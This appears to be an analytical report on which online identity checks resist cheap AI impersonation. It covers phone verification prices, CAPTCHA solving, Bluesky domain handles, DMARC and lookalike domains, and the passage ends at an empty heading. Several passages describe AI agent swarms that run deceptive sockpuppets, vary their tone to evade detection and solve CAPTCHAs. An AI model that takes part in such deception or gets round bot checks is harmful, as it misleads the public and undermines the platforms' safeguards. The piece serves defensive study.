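# Which Online Identity Mechanisms Survive Cheap AI Impersonation at Scale

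## Two kinds of fake identity, and what AI made cheap

Online identity mechanisms let a website, platform or reader learn something about who is behind an account, message or file. Five come up repeatedly in debates about AI and deception: usernames that are also web domains, cryptographic signatures, the verification badges that platforms put beside account names, signed editing histories attached to photographs and recordings, and credentials that limit each person to a fixed number of accounts. Software that produces humanlike writing, speech and faces has made two old kinds of fraud cheaper to commit, and a mechanism that stops one may do nothing about the other.

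Impersonation means presenting oneself as a particular real person or organisation. For example, a caller may sound like the company's finance director, or an account may carry a senator's name and portrait. Sockpuppetry means running accounts that appear to belong to separate, independent people, none of whom need exist. It appeals to attackers because a claim looks more credible when many distinct people seem to hold it, as *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains. Computer scientists use a wider term, the Sybil attack, for one party gaining influence in a system by holding many identities in it, whether the system counts votes, hands out free trials or picks servers for a network.

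Verifying the name on an account does not show whether the same operator runs other accounts. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates its articles across hundreds of web domains. If each of those sites opened a social media account under its own domain name, every account would pass a check that its holder controls the domain. Readers would see hundreds of correctly labelled sources, all run by one operation.

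Counting people correctly also doesn't verify the names they use. A man could prove to a platform that he is a real person with no other account there, then name his account after the central bank and announce a rate cut.

### What each mechanism proves

| Mechanism | What a successful check proves | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-verified handle | This account controls this web domain | Who is behind the domain, and how many other domains they hold |
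| Digital signature | This message came from this key | Whose key it is |
| Verification badge | This platform, or a body it trusts, vouches for this account | What exactly the platform checked |
| Provenance record | This file has this recorded history | Whether the scene in front of the camera was what it seemed |
| Personhood credential | This account belongs to a person who holds at most k accounts here | Which person, and whether they or a program are typing |

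The k in the last row is a small number fixed by rule, ideally one.

None of these propositions is about honesty. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), which proposes websites that admit only visitors vouched for by a person, states this limit explicitly. Its badge for publishers shows that a person vouched for the site, but does not prove who the person is, that they wrote the content, or that the content is true.

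The table also mixes three jobs that people often confuse. Identifying someone means establishing which person they are, as a border guard does with a passport. Authenticating means establishing that the current user holds the secret for an account or a name, which a password does without revealing anything about its owner. Counting means establishing that two accounts belong to two different people, which in principle requires neither a name nor a history. Adler and colleagues complain that many existing checks identify users when the site only wants to know whether they are people. The site demands a driving licence and a selfie, and then has sensitive documents to protect.

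### Keys, signatures and certificates

Four of the five mechanisms commonly use digital signatures, and platform badges can use them too. A program generates two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. Software then computes a third number, the signature, from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one letter of the message changes. Deriving the private key from the public key would take an impractical amount of computation by any publicly known method on today's computers.

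A valid signature ties a message to a key but not to a person. Keys take almost no effort to make, so requiring signatures does little to limit how many identities one person can run. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) considered a system in which every identity is a key pair and must send a signed "still here" message in each two-second window. In its measurements, a single laptop processor core kept about 80,000 identities active.

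A certificate links a public key to a fact about its holder, with a statement such as "this public key belongs to this bank", signed by an issuer that has checked the fact. A reader who already has the issuer's public key can verify the certificate without contacting anybody. The reader still relies on the issuer to check carefully, which is the weakest point of many such systems. In Porcelli's design, an issuer that signs without checking lets machines into every site that accepts its certificates, until the maintainers of the list of trusted issuers remove its key.

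Counting people also seems to need some kind of issuer. Porcelli cites the computer scientist John Douceur, who showed in 2002 that Sybil attacks are always possible without a logically central authority. Douceur left open the alternative of a trusted agency that certifies identities.

### What AI made cheap

Online deception used to depend on human labour, which Adler and colleagues point out limited both its scale and its quality. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The operation did not necessarily fail, since the agency may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust, but it does show how staffing limits the number of personas an operation can maintain and how fast it can revise them.

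The replacement they describe is the malicious AI swarm, which they define by five capabilities. Its agents

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- work towards common goals while each sounds different;
- adjust as they go to replies, engagement and signals from the platform;
- need very little human supervision;
- can operate on several platforms at once.

Most of these make sockpuppets more convincing or easier to run. The variation in tone also makes them harder to detect. To find sockpuppets without checking anybody's identity, platforms have relied on spotting behaviour too similar to be coincidence, such as accounts posting the same text or posting at the same times. Agents with their own slang, portraits and daily rhythms do not show that similarity. Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm could map a social network, join the communities most open to its message, test many small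 variants of a post and spread whichever worked, around the clock and for years.

Much of this is projection, and they say so. They call the harms to democracy "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and what advertisers reward. The documented part is smaller and consists of deepfakes in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and networks such as Pravda that seem to write mainly for the crawlers that collect AI training data. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on the risks in Africa, recommends measuring swarm features by degree, since a real operation may combine automated agents with human strategists, local-language specialists and paid influencers. That seems right, because an operation can do plenty of damage with two or three of the five capabilities.

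The evidence that AI can pass for a person in conversation is much firmer, at least in writing. In Jones and Bergen's (2026) *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, interrogators exchanged text messages with a human and a machine at the same time, then said which was the human. Over 1,023 five-minute games, they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which anyone can download and run, 56% of the time. Both results depended on a prompt telling the model to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Without it, the figures fell to 36% and 38%, but an attacker could easily write such a prompt. In a later round with fifteen-minute conversations, interrogators still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. Knowing a lot about language models did not reliably help them. Jones, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human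 Than Real Humans*, advises people to be "much less confident" that a stranger online is human.

These experiments tested whether a machine can pass for a human, which is what a sockpuppet needs. An impersonator has to pass for a particular person, often by voice or on camera, and the evidence on that is mixed. Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling synthetic voices from recorded human ones. They also mistook many real people for machines. Live speech was harder to fake, and no system passed the Turing test for spoken dialogue in *Human or Machine?* (2026).

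AI agents did even worse on live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 unsuspecting people on video calls with AI agents, and 80.5% said afterwards that they had realized within ten seconds. That figure may be too high, because participants were asked how long it took them to realize they were talking to an AI, which told them that they had been. Still, the agents took 3.79 seconds on average to reply, while English speakers leave gaps of about a quarter of a second, and people can notice that difference without training. Engineers can probably fix the delay, and an impersonator who cannot yet hold a live call can leave a voice message instead.

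### What it means for a mechanism to survive

A mechanism survives cheap AI impersonation if cheaper text, voices and faces do not by themselves lower the cost of defeating it. Voice recognition at a bank does not survive. Checking a selfie against a driving licence also fails, since image generators can produce both. Digital signatures survive because even a perfect copy of someone's voice does not help an attacker compute their private key.

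The idea assumes that AI cannot pass as a person offline or get past state-of-the-art cryptography, as Adler and colleagues said in 2024. The first limit exists because AI has no human body, so it also applies to any check that requires showing up in person. The second holds only while nobody, human or machine, has an efficient way to solve certain hard mathematical problems. A model that broke a signature scheme would do so through mathematical research rather than by impersonating someone, so that risk needs to be assessed separately.

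A mechanism can survive AI impersonation without being secure, since thieves can still steal keys and people can still rent out their credentials, much as they could before. The test also has to cover the whole mechanism, including enrolment and account recovery. If an issuer gives unforgeable credentials to anyone who passes a video interview, the mechanism fails even though the cryptography survives. It also fails if a help desk resets a login because the caller's voice sounds familiar.

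Detecting AI-made content cannot replace any of this. Adler and colleagues describe a large network of AI-run sockpuppet accounts that only repost what real people wrote. Even a perfect detector would flag none of these posts, although the accounts are fake.

### When fake identities pay

An attacker's decision can be written as a short inequality. Let c be the listed price of one attempt at a fake identity, s the share of attempts that pass the check, n the number of working identities the attack needs, F the fixed cost of software and preparation, and V the value gained. On average one working identity takes 1/s attempts, so it costs c/s, and the attack pays when

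n(c/s) + F < V.

In an invented example, each attempt costs 50 cents and one in four succeeds, so a working account costs $2. A thousand accounts plus $3,000 of preparation cost $5,000, and the attack is worthwhile for any prize above that. The formula assumes that the attacker pays for failures. If the seller replaces accounts that don't work, each identity costs c, here 50 cents, and the same attack costs $3,500.

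AI raises s when synthetic faces pass a check that used to stop them, and it lowers F when software replaces writers. In these terms, a mechanism survives if c/s does not change.

For impersonation, n is usually 1. One convincing call from a fake finance director can be worth millions, so no plausible price per attempt will deter the attacker, and the defence has to push s close to zero. A moderate price can work against sockpuppets, because the attacker pays it n times.

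*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) gives a toy example that shows how high the price of an identity must be to deter fakes. Participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the identities they hold, three other identities are present, and each identity costs 0.1. Someone with one identity expects 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and someone with two expects 10 × 2/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. The most profitable number to hold is 14. To make even a second identity unprofitable, the price has to exceed 1.5, and then an honest participant spends more than 1.5 to collect 2.5. In general, a price high enough to deter attackers also burdens honest participants. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), discussing schemes that make users invest in their connections to others, observes that any cost most people can afford is a modest business expense for a wealthy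 attacker.

The inequality also makes the defense look stronger than it is, because it treats identities as separate purchases when one phone number can often verify several accounts. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Identity Amortization* that pricing each account separately overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

It also counts only the cost of entry. As Maleki and colleagues note, the longer an attacker keeps an identity, the less its one-off cost comes to per period. The $2 account above, kept for two years, costs about eight cents a month. Human-run sockpuppets also required paying someone for those two years, and AI removes most of that expense. *A Review of Techniques to Mitigate Sybil Attacks* (2012) reports an economic analysis that favoured recurring fees over a single test because a one-off cost is spread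 over time, though honest users would have to keep paying the fees too.

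## What a fake account costs when the check is a phone number or a puzzle

Most large platforms limit how many accounts a person can open by requiring a phone number. The platform texts a one-time code to the number, and the account opens when the person enters the code. The platform can then refuse to open more accounts on that number, but it doesn't check who owns it. The scheme works only to the extent that phone numbers are hard to get. For most people they are, because a second number means a second SIM card (the chip that ties a phone to a mobile subscription) and often a second bill.

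A business can spread the price of a SIM card across many fake accounts. A SIM farm is a bank of equipment holding thousands of SIM cards, and its operators sell the verification codes that arrive on them. Each platform checks only its own records, so a number already used to open a Facebook account still works on Amazon, Tinder and Steam. One card can therefore serve hundreds of platforms, as the researcher Anton Dek explains in the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Vendors earn back the price of the card by selling codes for a few popular apps, then profit from codes for all the others.

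### The Cambridge index

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the first systematic study of this market. Its Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) records the daily price of one SMS verification for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The team found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. The index uses prices from four of those at any one time, though the number given in COTSI's *Methodology* is five. Each average gives more weight to vendors with more verifications in stock. The published analysis covers 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

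Over that year a verification cost $4.93 on average in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. Worldwide averages by platform were $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.12 for Amazon, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

X and WhatsApp can both send the same kind of text message, so something else must explain the tenfold price gap between them. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-wrote the study, suggests in Reuters' *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* that messaging apps may vet new users more strictly. WhatsApp told Reuters that it also screens users by "technical and behavioral signals". Another likely reason is that WhatsApp and Telegram show phone numbers to other users, so an account posing as a Brazilian voter needs a Brazilian number. If stricter vetting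 explains much of the gap, platforms can make fake accounts considerably more expensive without waiting for telephone law to change.

Visible phone numbers may also explain why prices rose before elections. The team tracked prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections and found average rises of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but no link on Facebook or Instagram. The team attributes the rises to influence operations buying local numbers, which fits because prices moved only where a local number matters. But prices also rise when supply shrinks, so a messaging app that tightened its checks before a vote would cause the same pattern. Either way, a 15% rise adds about 15 cents to a $1.02 price, too little to deter buyers.

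### What 10,000 accounts cost

At list price, 10,000 verifications cost $1,000 at $0.10 each and $49,300 at $4.93. But when the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one big provider and over 90% with another. Dek attributes much of the difference to the type of SIM. Virtual numbers, which firms rent out in bulk for business use, often carry data that identifies them as virtual, and many platforms now block them. A physical SIM from an ordinary carrier is much harder to distinguish from a normal customer's.

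If the buyer pays for failures, 10,000 working accounts cost:

| Attempts that succeed | At $0.10 per attempt | At $4.93 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,000 | $49,300 |
| 90% | $1,111 | $54,778 |
| 21% | $4,762 | $234,762 |

The success rates in the two lower rows come from one platform in one country, so those rows are illustrations rather than estimates. They still show why people buy physical SIMs. A verification that works 90% of the time is the better buy until it costs 4.3 times as much as one that works 21% of the time. Failures can also get an attacker's IP address banned, and price lists don't include that expense.

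These are small sums for an organised operation. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. At ten cents per account, phone verification for all of them would have cost $114.

AI has little to do with that price, because a language model cannot receive a text message without a phone number, and better models do not make numbers cheaper. SMS verification therefore survives AI impersonation, but it was a weak check to begin with. AI has made each fake account more useful to its owner, while passing the check still costs about ten cents.

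### What list prices leave out

The list price of a fake account covers getting past the signup check, but it doesn't show how long the account will last before the platform removes it. For *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, an annual test for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Riga, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) bought likes, comments, shares and followers on seven platforms in autumn 2025 and identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered them. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. The rate varied widely by platform, with 82% removed on X, 39% on Facebook, 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok.

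Account removals raise the effective price more on some platforms than on others. If 82% of $0.10 accounts on X disappear within five weeks, each surviving account has cost about $0.56. On TikTok, the $0.11 price barely changes. These estimates are rough because the accounts in the test were selling engagement in bulk, which is conspicuous. A sockpuppet that posts twice a day about gardening and local politics may well last longer.

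List prices can also overstate what a fake account costs. In the same test, a ready-made account on Instagram or X cost about one euro cent, far below the index's average for a single verification. Sellers can register accounts wherever numbers are cheapest, and small vendors resell existing ones. Dek adds that state actors often rely on their own infrastructure, so their costs don't appear on any public list.

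### Would stricter SIM rules help?

*Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) reports that the Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to more expensive SIM cards and stricter rules for buying them, including photo ID. The team believes, according to the same article, that regulating SIM cards and enforcing ID checks would help curb the market. They may be right, but comparing countries can't establish this, because countries such as Japan and Russia differ in many other ways, including how many people want an account there and how many vendors compete to supply one. Expensive SIM cards alone might also explain the whole price gap, with the ID rule adding nothing. Tracking prices in one country before and after it changed its rules would provide better evidence.

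Britain may provide some evidence of what banning SIM farms does. In April 2025 it became the first European country to pass a law against them, but the ban was not yet in force when the study period ended. New messaging rules from Ofcom, the communications regulator, are due to start at the same time as the ban. Temporary British numbers were still on offer in September 2026, according to *The new threat from Russia and China is in your mobile phone* (2026), and some customers only wanted to shop or date online without giving their own number.

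After Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, vendors suspended verifications on Russian numbers by September 2025, but those based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. The government has since approved limits on SIM boxes (devices that hold many SIM cards), including a ban on selling them to private individuals, according to CNews' *Мошенникам не дадут SIM-боксы, даже если очень попросят* (2026).

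That displacement seems a bigger problem for national rules than the doubt about causation. Roozenbeek points out that a Facebook account opened in Russia can post about American elections without most readers noticing. On such a platform, attackers can pay the lowest price charged for an account in any country, so strict rules in Japan make no difference. Those rules do matter on WhatsApp, where a Japanese persona needs a Japanese number. X has begun showing accounts' countries of origin, which could make national rules matter there too, but many vendors sell ways around such labels.

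SIM registration also fails to tie every number to its real user. *PTA Blocked 5.8 Million SIMs and 28 Million Fake IMEIs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pakistan's regulator blocked 5.8 million SIMs in the 2025–26 financial year, including 2.9 million registered to identity cards that were cancelled, impounded or in the names of dead people. Accurate records would not solve the problem either, because registered owners can receive codes for other people. ThaiCERT's *Europol Dismantles SIM Farm Network Supporting Over 49 Million Fake Accounts Worldwide* describes a network that let ordinary SIM card owners earn money by doing this for strangers. Police took down the network's sites in October 2025.

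From 1 January 2027, India will require messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram to stop working on phones without an active SIM, Hruthin (2026) reports in the newspaper *Kannada Prabha*. This replaces a one-time check with a continuing one. If it works as intended, a seller would have to hand over the SIM or reserve it for as long as the account runs, instead of selling a single code. That should raise prices far more than requiring ID to buy a SIM, though nobody has measured the effect yet.

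Governments can also interfere with sign-ups when the check runs over the phone network. Heise online's *Russia blocks 2-factor SMS for Telegram and WhatsApp* describes Russian operators blocking the texts and calls that carry codes for the two apps.

### Puzzles

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out every square that contains a bus. Platforms often combine it with the phone check. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues used software to open accounts, X and Instagram typically required a CAPTCHA, while TikTok and YouTube let the software through without one.

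Puzzles were cheap to defeat long before AI could solve them reliably. By 2010, Porcelli notes, a market resold human puzzle-solving for as little as $1 per thousand puzzles. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven paid solving services from today's industry, which combines human workers with software. The services charged between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles and passed the puzzle-based checks 100% of the time. One puzzle on each of 10,000 sign-ups therefore adds between $1 and $50 to a phone-verification cost of $1,000.

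AI solvers at first cost more than human solvers. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) cites a 2025 system that solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 types at $24 per thousand. The paper's own solver runs on the attacker's computer with no fee per puzzle, and it correctly labelled 85.4% of individual images. In a simulated year in which the puzzles' operator altered the images every month to cause errors, the solver kept learning and recovered each time.

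Other results vary with the test. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best agents scored about 40% on a 2025 benchmark and that its own system scored 71% on real-world puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general-purpose AI models, from companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on ten kinds of puzzle. The best model solved 90% of puzzles on clean pages, 79% on cluttered pages and 62% of harder variants. When the test also required a plausible record of clicks and drags, the top score was 45%, and the model that had led on clean pages fell to 24%.

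With the models available in spring 2026, checking how someone solves a puzzle still caught many machines. But an attacker who succeeds 45% of the time and can retry freely needs only 2.2 attempts per success on average, and can still pay people to solve the puzzles instead.

Many sites now score visitors silently instead of showing them puzzles. Ousat and colleagues found Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which works this way, on 67% of the sites where they detected one of four major bot defences. The paid services passed it only 23% of the time. That is a real improvement, but the score depended heavily on whether the visitor's browser carried an established consumer account. Attackers can acquire such accounts, and once an AI agent had one, the check added no measurable cost per attempt.

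### Small fees

A platform could also charge for an account. A fee has one clear advantage over a phone number check, because an attacker can spread the price of a SIM card across hundreds of sites but must pay each platform's fee separately. Charging $1 per sign-up would raise the list-price cost of 10,000 accounts from $1,000 to $11,000.

The fee does not have to stop every attacker. For *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed people who have fought fraud at large platforms and concluded that protection is good enough when it makes fraud "not worth the effort". Fraudsters keep testing platforms to find the easiest one, so a fee works partly by sending them to a competitor. Gurley and Allen also warn that friction costs a platform money in the short term, which helps explain why sign-up is usually free.

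A sign-up fee would have to be high to deter fake accounts. An operation that expects to gain $50,000 from 10,000 accounts, at ten cents per verification, still profits at any fee below $4.90 per account. That is a lot to ask of a new user in a poor country. Telegram has made some people buy a week's premium subscription to receive their sign-up code. It blamed the price that mobile operators charge for texts, so this was not an attempt to deter bots, but Tech-ish (2025) objected that the burden falls disproportionately on users in poorer countries. Paid verification badges avoid that problem by leaving the basic account free, but operators can then still create fake accounts without paying the fee.

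For an impersonator, who needs only one account, even the Japanese phone check costs less than $5.

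## Handles tied to a web domain

Bluesky, a social network much like Twitter, lets a user who controls a web domain adopt it as a username. This tests the name on an account, which a phone check does not do. The New York Times, for example, posts as @nytimes.com, and nobody else can take that handle without gaining control of the newspaper's domain.

A successful check proves that whoever controls the account and whoever controls the domain, often the same person, have agreed to link the two. It does not show whose domain it is, and the result holds only at the time of the check, because domains expire and change hands.

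### How Bluesky checks a handle

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of open rules that other social apps can use too. Every account has a permanent identifier, a string such as did:plc:z72i7hdynmk6r22z27h6tvur, and a public document listing its current handle and its public keys. References between accounts and posts use the identifier, as Suder (2026), in *ATProto in Practice #1*, explains, so a user can change handles and keep the same account. The check has four steps:

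1. The user publishes the account's identifier under the domain, either as a text record in the DNS (the internet's directory of domain names) or in a small file at a fixed address on the website.
2. The user enters the domain as their handle, which adds it to the account's public document.
3. Bluesky looks up the domain and reads the identifier there.
4. Bluesky fetches the document for that identifier and confirms that it lists the domain.

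Steps 3 and 4 check the link in opposite directions, and AT Protocol's official specification, *Handle*, requires both. Without step 3, any Bluesky account could list nytimes.com in its own document and claim to be the newspaper. Without step 4, someone could publish a stranger's identifier under an insulting domain and give that stranger's account a second name.

When the check fails, Bluesky shows "Invalid Handle" in place of the domain, but the account keeps working. The specification recommends repeating the check periodically, which seems to limit stale links. In 2024 Verisign, the company that runs the .com registry, found that 0.23% of 47,885 domain handles on Bluesky no longer matched the DNS, compared with 9.10% for verified organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub and 35.85% for a scheme that permanently records links between domains and cryptocurrency wallets on a blockchain.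 Bluesky's links were also young at the time, and stale links build up as domains lapse at renewal, according to Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese (2026), in *Zombies in Alternate Realities*.

Someone who buys a lapsed domain can use it as a handle but does not get the old account, its posts or its followers, because those are tied to the account's permanent identifier. The buyer does receive visitors from old web links that contain the handle.

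An attacker who can tamper with DNS answers could pass the check for a domain they don't own. The specification does not require DNSSEC, the system of signatures that would expose such tampering. Syverson and Gerakines (2026) point out in *Onions in the ATmosphere* that with the common type of identifier, the attacker must also create a public document claiming the handle, which Bluesky's directory logs permanently. Someone would still have to check the log to notice the attack. Syverson and Gerakines knew of no easy way for ordinary users to run the two-way check themselves before they wrote a browser extension for it, so most of Bluesky's 45 million users rely on the app to do it properly.

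The same log records every handle an account has used, and users can't erase it. This helps readers who suspect that an account has changed its name to pose as someone, but it can also expose people who switched from their real name to a pseudonym.

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, has a simpler version of the check. A user adds a link to their profile, and Mastodon marks it in green if the linked page contains a special link back to the profile. This proves control of one web page, so a university staff page is enough and the user doesn't have to buy a domain. But the username stays the same, and readers see the green link only if they open the profile.

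### One check, two reporters

In December 2024 the New York Times began giving its reporters handles under its own domain. *NYTimes reporters getting verified profiles on Bluesky* (2024) shows the DNS record for the data journalist Dylan Freedman. An earlier essay, *Bluesky, AT Protocol, and the exciting possibilities of URLs as usernames* (2023), had suggested that organisations could delegate verification this way. The newspaper decides who gets a handle and can delete the record when a reporter leaves.

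Now suppose an attacker registers nytimes-newsroom.com, an invented example, and copies Freedman's name and photograph.

| | The reporter | The attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | @dylanfreedman.nytimes.com | @dylanfreedman.nytimes-newsroom.com |
| Who adds the DNS record | The New York Times | The attacker |
| Identifier in the record | Freedman's | The attacker's |
| Handle in that account's document | Matches | Matches |
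| Result | Pass | Pass |

Both results are correct, since the attacker controls nytimes-newsroom.com. A reader can tell the accounts apart only by knowing that the newspaper's domain is nytimes.com and that the last part of a domain name identifies its owner. The specification includes a warning about handles such as paypa1.com, which has the digit 1 in place of the letter l.

By default, domain handles prevent impersonation with lookalike letters from other alphabets. Handles may contain only unaccented Latin letters, digits, hyphens and full stops, so a domain with a Cyrillic "а" appears as a conspicuous code beginning "xn--". Apps may choose to display the original characters, which makes this kind of impersonation possible again. If they don't, people whose names use other scripts have to transliterate them or accept an unreadable handle.

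### What impersonators did on Bluesky

In November 2024, Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech searched by hand for copies of the 500 most-followed accounts on Bluesky. His audit, published on Indicator, covered 305 accounts in the names of individual people. He found 140 copies in all, and at least 74 of the 305 accounts had one or more. Among the 100 most-followed named individuals, 44 had at least one copy. Only 16% of the copies he reviewed were labeled as impersonation.

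Mantzarlis called these accounts doppelgängers instead of impersonators because he could not always tell whether the bigger account was genuine. Most were crude copies with the same photograph and biography. The median doppelgänger had 90 followers, enough to put it in the top 5% of Bluesky accounts at the time.

Most of these accounts provide little evidence about the strength of the domain check, because impersonators on Bluesky can skip it. New users get a free handle ending in bsky.social, and anyone can register a celebrity's name there with a small variation. A more damaging case in the audit is that of the media analyst Kat Abughazaleh, who posted as @katmabu.bsky.social while an impostor had bought katmabu.com and was using it as a handle. Only the impostor could prove control of the more official-looking name.

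Tedium's *Stupidest Drama Ever* (2024) reports that, a few weeks later, someone bought the domain matching the name of Conor Sen, a Bloomberg columnist, and tried to sell it to him. A fake account in the name of the entrepreneur Sam Parr then advised Sen to pay $10,000 to $25,000 to protect his identity, and its operator used other sockpuppets to back up the advice. When the real Parr arrived to object, Bluesky's moderators blocked him by mistake. Tedium linked the same operator to fake accounts or domains in the names of at least five other people, including the blogger Matt Yglesias.

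The writer, Ernie Smith, had argued with the fake Parr and could not identify the person behind it, so the claim that one operator ran all these accounts rests on his own quick analysis. Whether or not that is right, anyone can register an unclaimed domain in someone else's name and then pass the check. US law has prohibited registering such names in bad faith since 1999, but enforcing it can require an expensive lawsuit.

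Impersonators could also exploit Bluesky's advice that well-known users switch from a bsky.social handle to a domain, because the switch released the old handle, which an impersonator could then claim. Since 19 December 2024, Bluesky has reserved the old handle for the user who gave it up, as Ulanoff describes in *Bluesky just made it harder for someone to steal your name*.

The company also quadrupled its moderation team and introduced a system to detect impersonation. Two weeks after the audit, Mantzarlis found that Bluesky had removed around two-thirds of the duplicates, according to ABC News' *Bluesky finds with growth comes growing pains*. Bluesky removed them through moderation, which doesn't require the real person to own a domain.

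Nobody seems to have repeated the audit. The nearest later figure comes from Bluesky's transparency report (Bluesky, 2026). Users reported impersonation 14,680 times in 2025, out of 9.97 million reports of all kinds. That probably understates the problem, because Bluesky added more detailed reporting categories only late in the year and could not sort many older reports into them. The company also removed 3,619 accounts for suspected involvement in influence operations, and said the tactics it saw included impersonating journalists and researchers.

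### How many accounts use a domain

*Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest early count, covering 5,077,159 handles collected in March 2024. Of these, 98.9% ended in bsky.social and 57,202 did not. Nearly all of those 57,202 used the DNS record instead of the web file, perhaps because a DNS record does not require running a website.

More than 270,000 accounts had a domain handle by April 2025, according to Bluesky (2025). The transparency report published in January 2026 put the number at over 309,000, or about 0.75% of 41.41 million users, compared with 1.1% in the 2024 count. The two sources may count differently, but domain handles have not spread to ordinary users as the network has grown.

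Bluesky has also tried selling domains to its users, without much success. *Bluesky made more money selling T-shirts mocking Mark Zuckerberg in one day* (Morris, 2025) reports that one day of shirt sales earned more than two years of domain sales. This is weak evidence about demand for domain handles, since people can buy a domain elsewhere or use one they already have.

A stranger would recognize few of the domains. Balduf and colleagues found 51,879 separate registered domains behind the handles, and only 2.8% were among the million most popular sites. The check doesn't prove whose domain it is, but a .gov domain must belong to a US public body because the registry accepts no one else. The *Bluesky handles directory*, an independent tally, lists 371 handles ending in .gov and 96,426 ending in .com, which anyone can register.

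### What email shows about lookalikes

Email has used domain checks for about two decades. It originally let any sender write any address in the "From" line, and three standards now address that:

- SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares the sender with that list, using a return address that readers normally don't see.
- DKIM adds a digital signature to the message. The receiver checks it against a public key in the domain's DNS records.
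- DMARC requires that the domain in the visible "From" line match the domain that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the owner ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Large mail providers have made these records close to compulsory for bulk senders. Google and Yahoo began requiring them in February 2024, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mailboxes in May 2025. But a sender can meet the DMARC requirement with the weakest policy, under which the domain owner requests no action against forgeries. In 2017, the US government ordered its civilian agencies to adopt a stricter policy, under which receivers are asked to reject forgeries.

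DMARC makes it much harder to forge mail from an exact domain if the domain's owner enforces it. It doesn't stop a fraudster from registering a similar domain and setting up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly on it. Mail from that domain passes every check because the fraudster does control the domain, just as the fake reporter does on Bluesky.

Similar domains are easy to find in fraud data. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) counted 19,511 attack domains containing the word "whatsapp". Its count for Logitech, the second-ranked brand, is less reliable because the search term "logi" also matches "login". The largest batch in the study was 2,168 domains bought through one registrar in a single day.

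Lookalike domains can also last a long time. In *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), a study of scam text messages, 67 of 100 randomly chosen scam domains imitated brands, with names such as hsbc-cancel-payment. The median lifetime across 5,854 scam domains was 118 days, much longer than the few hours an impersonator on Bluesky may need.

### Is the domain check enough?

Some Bluesky users argued that domain handles were enough and opposed adding anything else. They said that a domain handle has one exact meaning, appears on every post, and does not require a moderator to judge who is important enough to verify. They added that a badge would not stop anyone from opening an unverified account with a celebrity's name and photograph. It would only help readers compare the fake account with the real one, which a domain already lets them do.

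They are right about badges, and the argument is persuasive for an organisation with a famous website. But most people have no domain that strangers would recognise. A domain in the columnist Sen's own name would have looked equally plausible whether he or the extortionist had registered it. "The domain verification thing just isn't going to work," he told Tedium.

Even a well-known domain helps only if readers know to expect it. The Tor Project, which makes anonymity software, uses the handle @torproject.org. While writing their paper, Gerakines and Syverson, who is one of Tor's original designers, came across @torproject.bsky.social. They thought it might belong to someone at the Tor Project, but it did not.

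Smith (2025) adds some practical objections in *Blue Checkmark Revival*. Owners must renew a domain every year at a price that can rise, and one failed card payment can end the verification. They also have to secure the domain, for example by turning on two-factor authentication. If someone takes it, Bluesky cannot return it, and the owner may need to go to court. Smith preferred to keep domain handles as one part of a larger system, and Bluesky added badges in April 2025.

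### The price of passing

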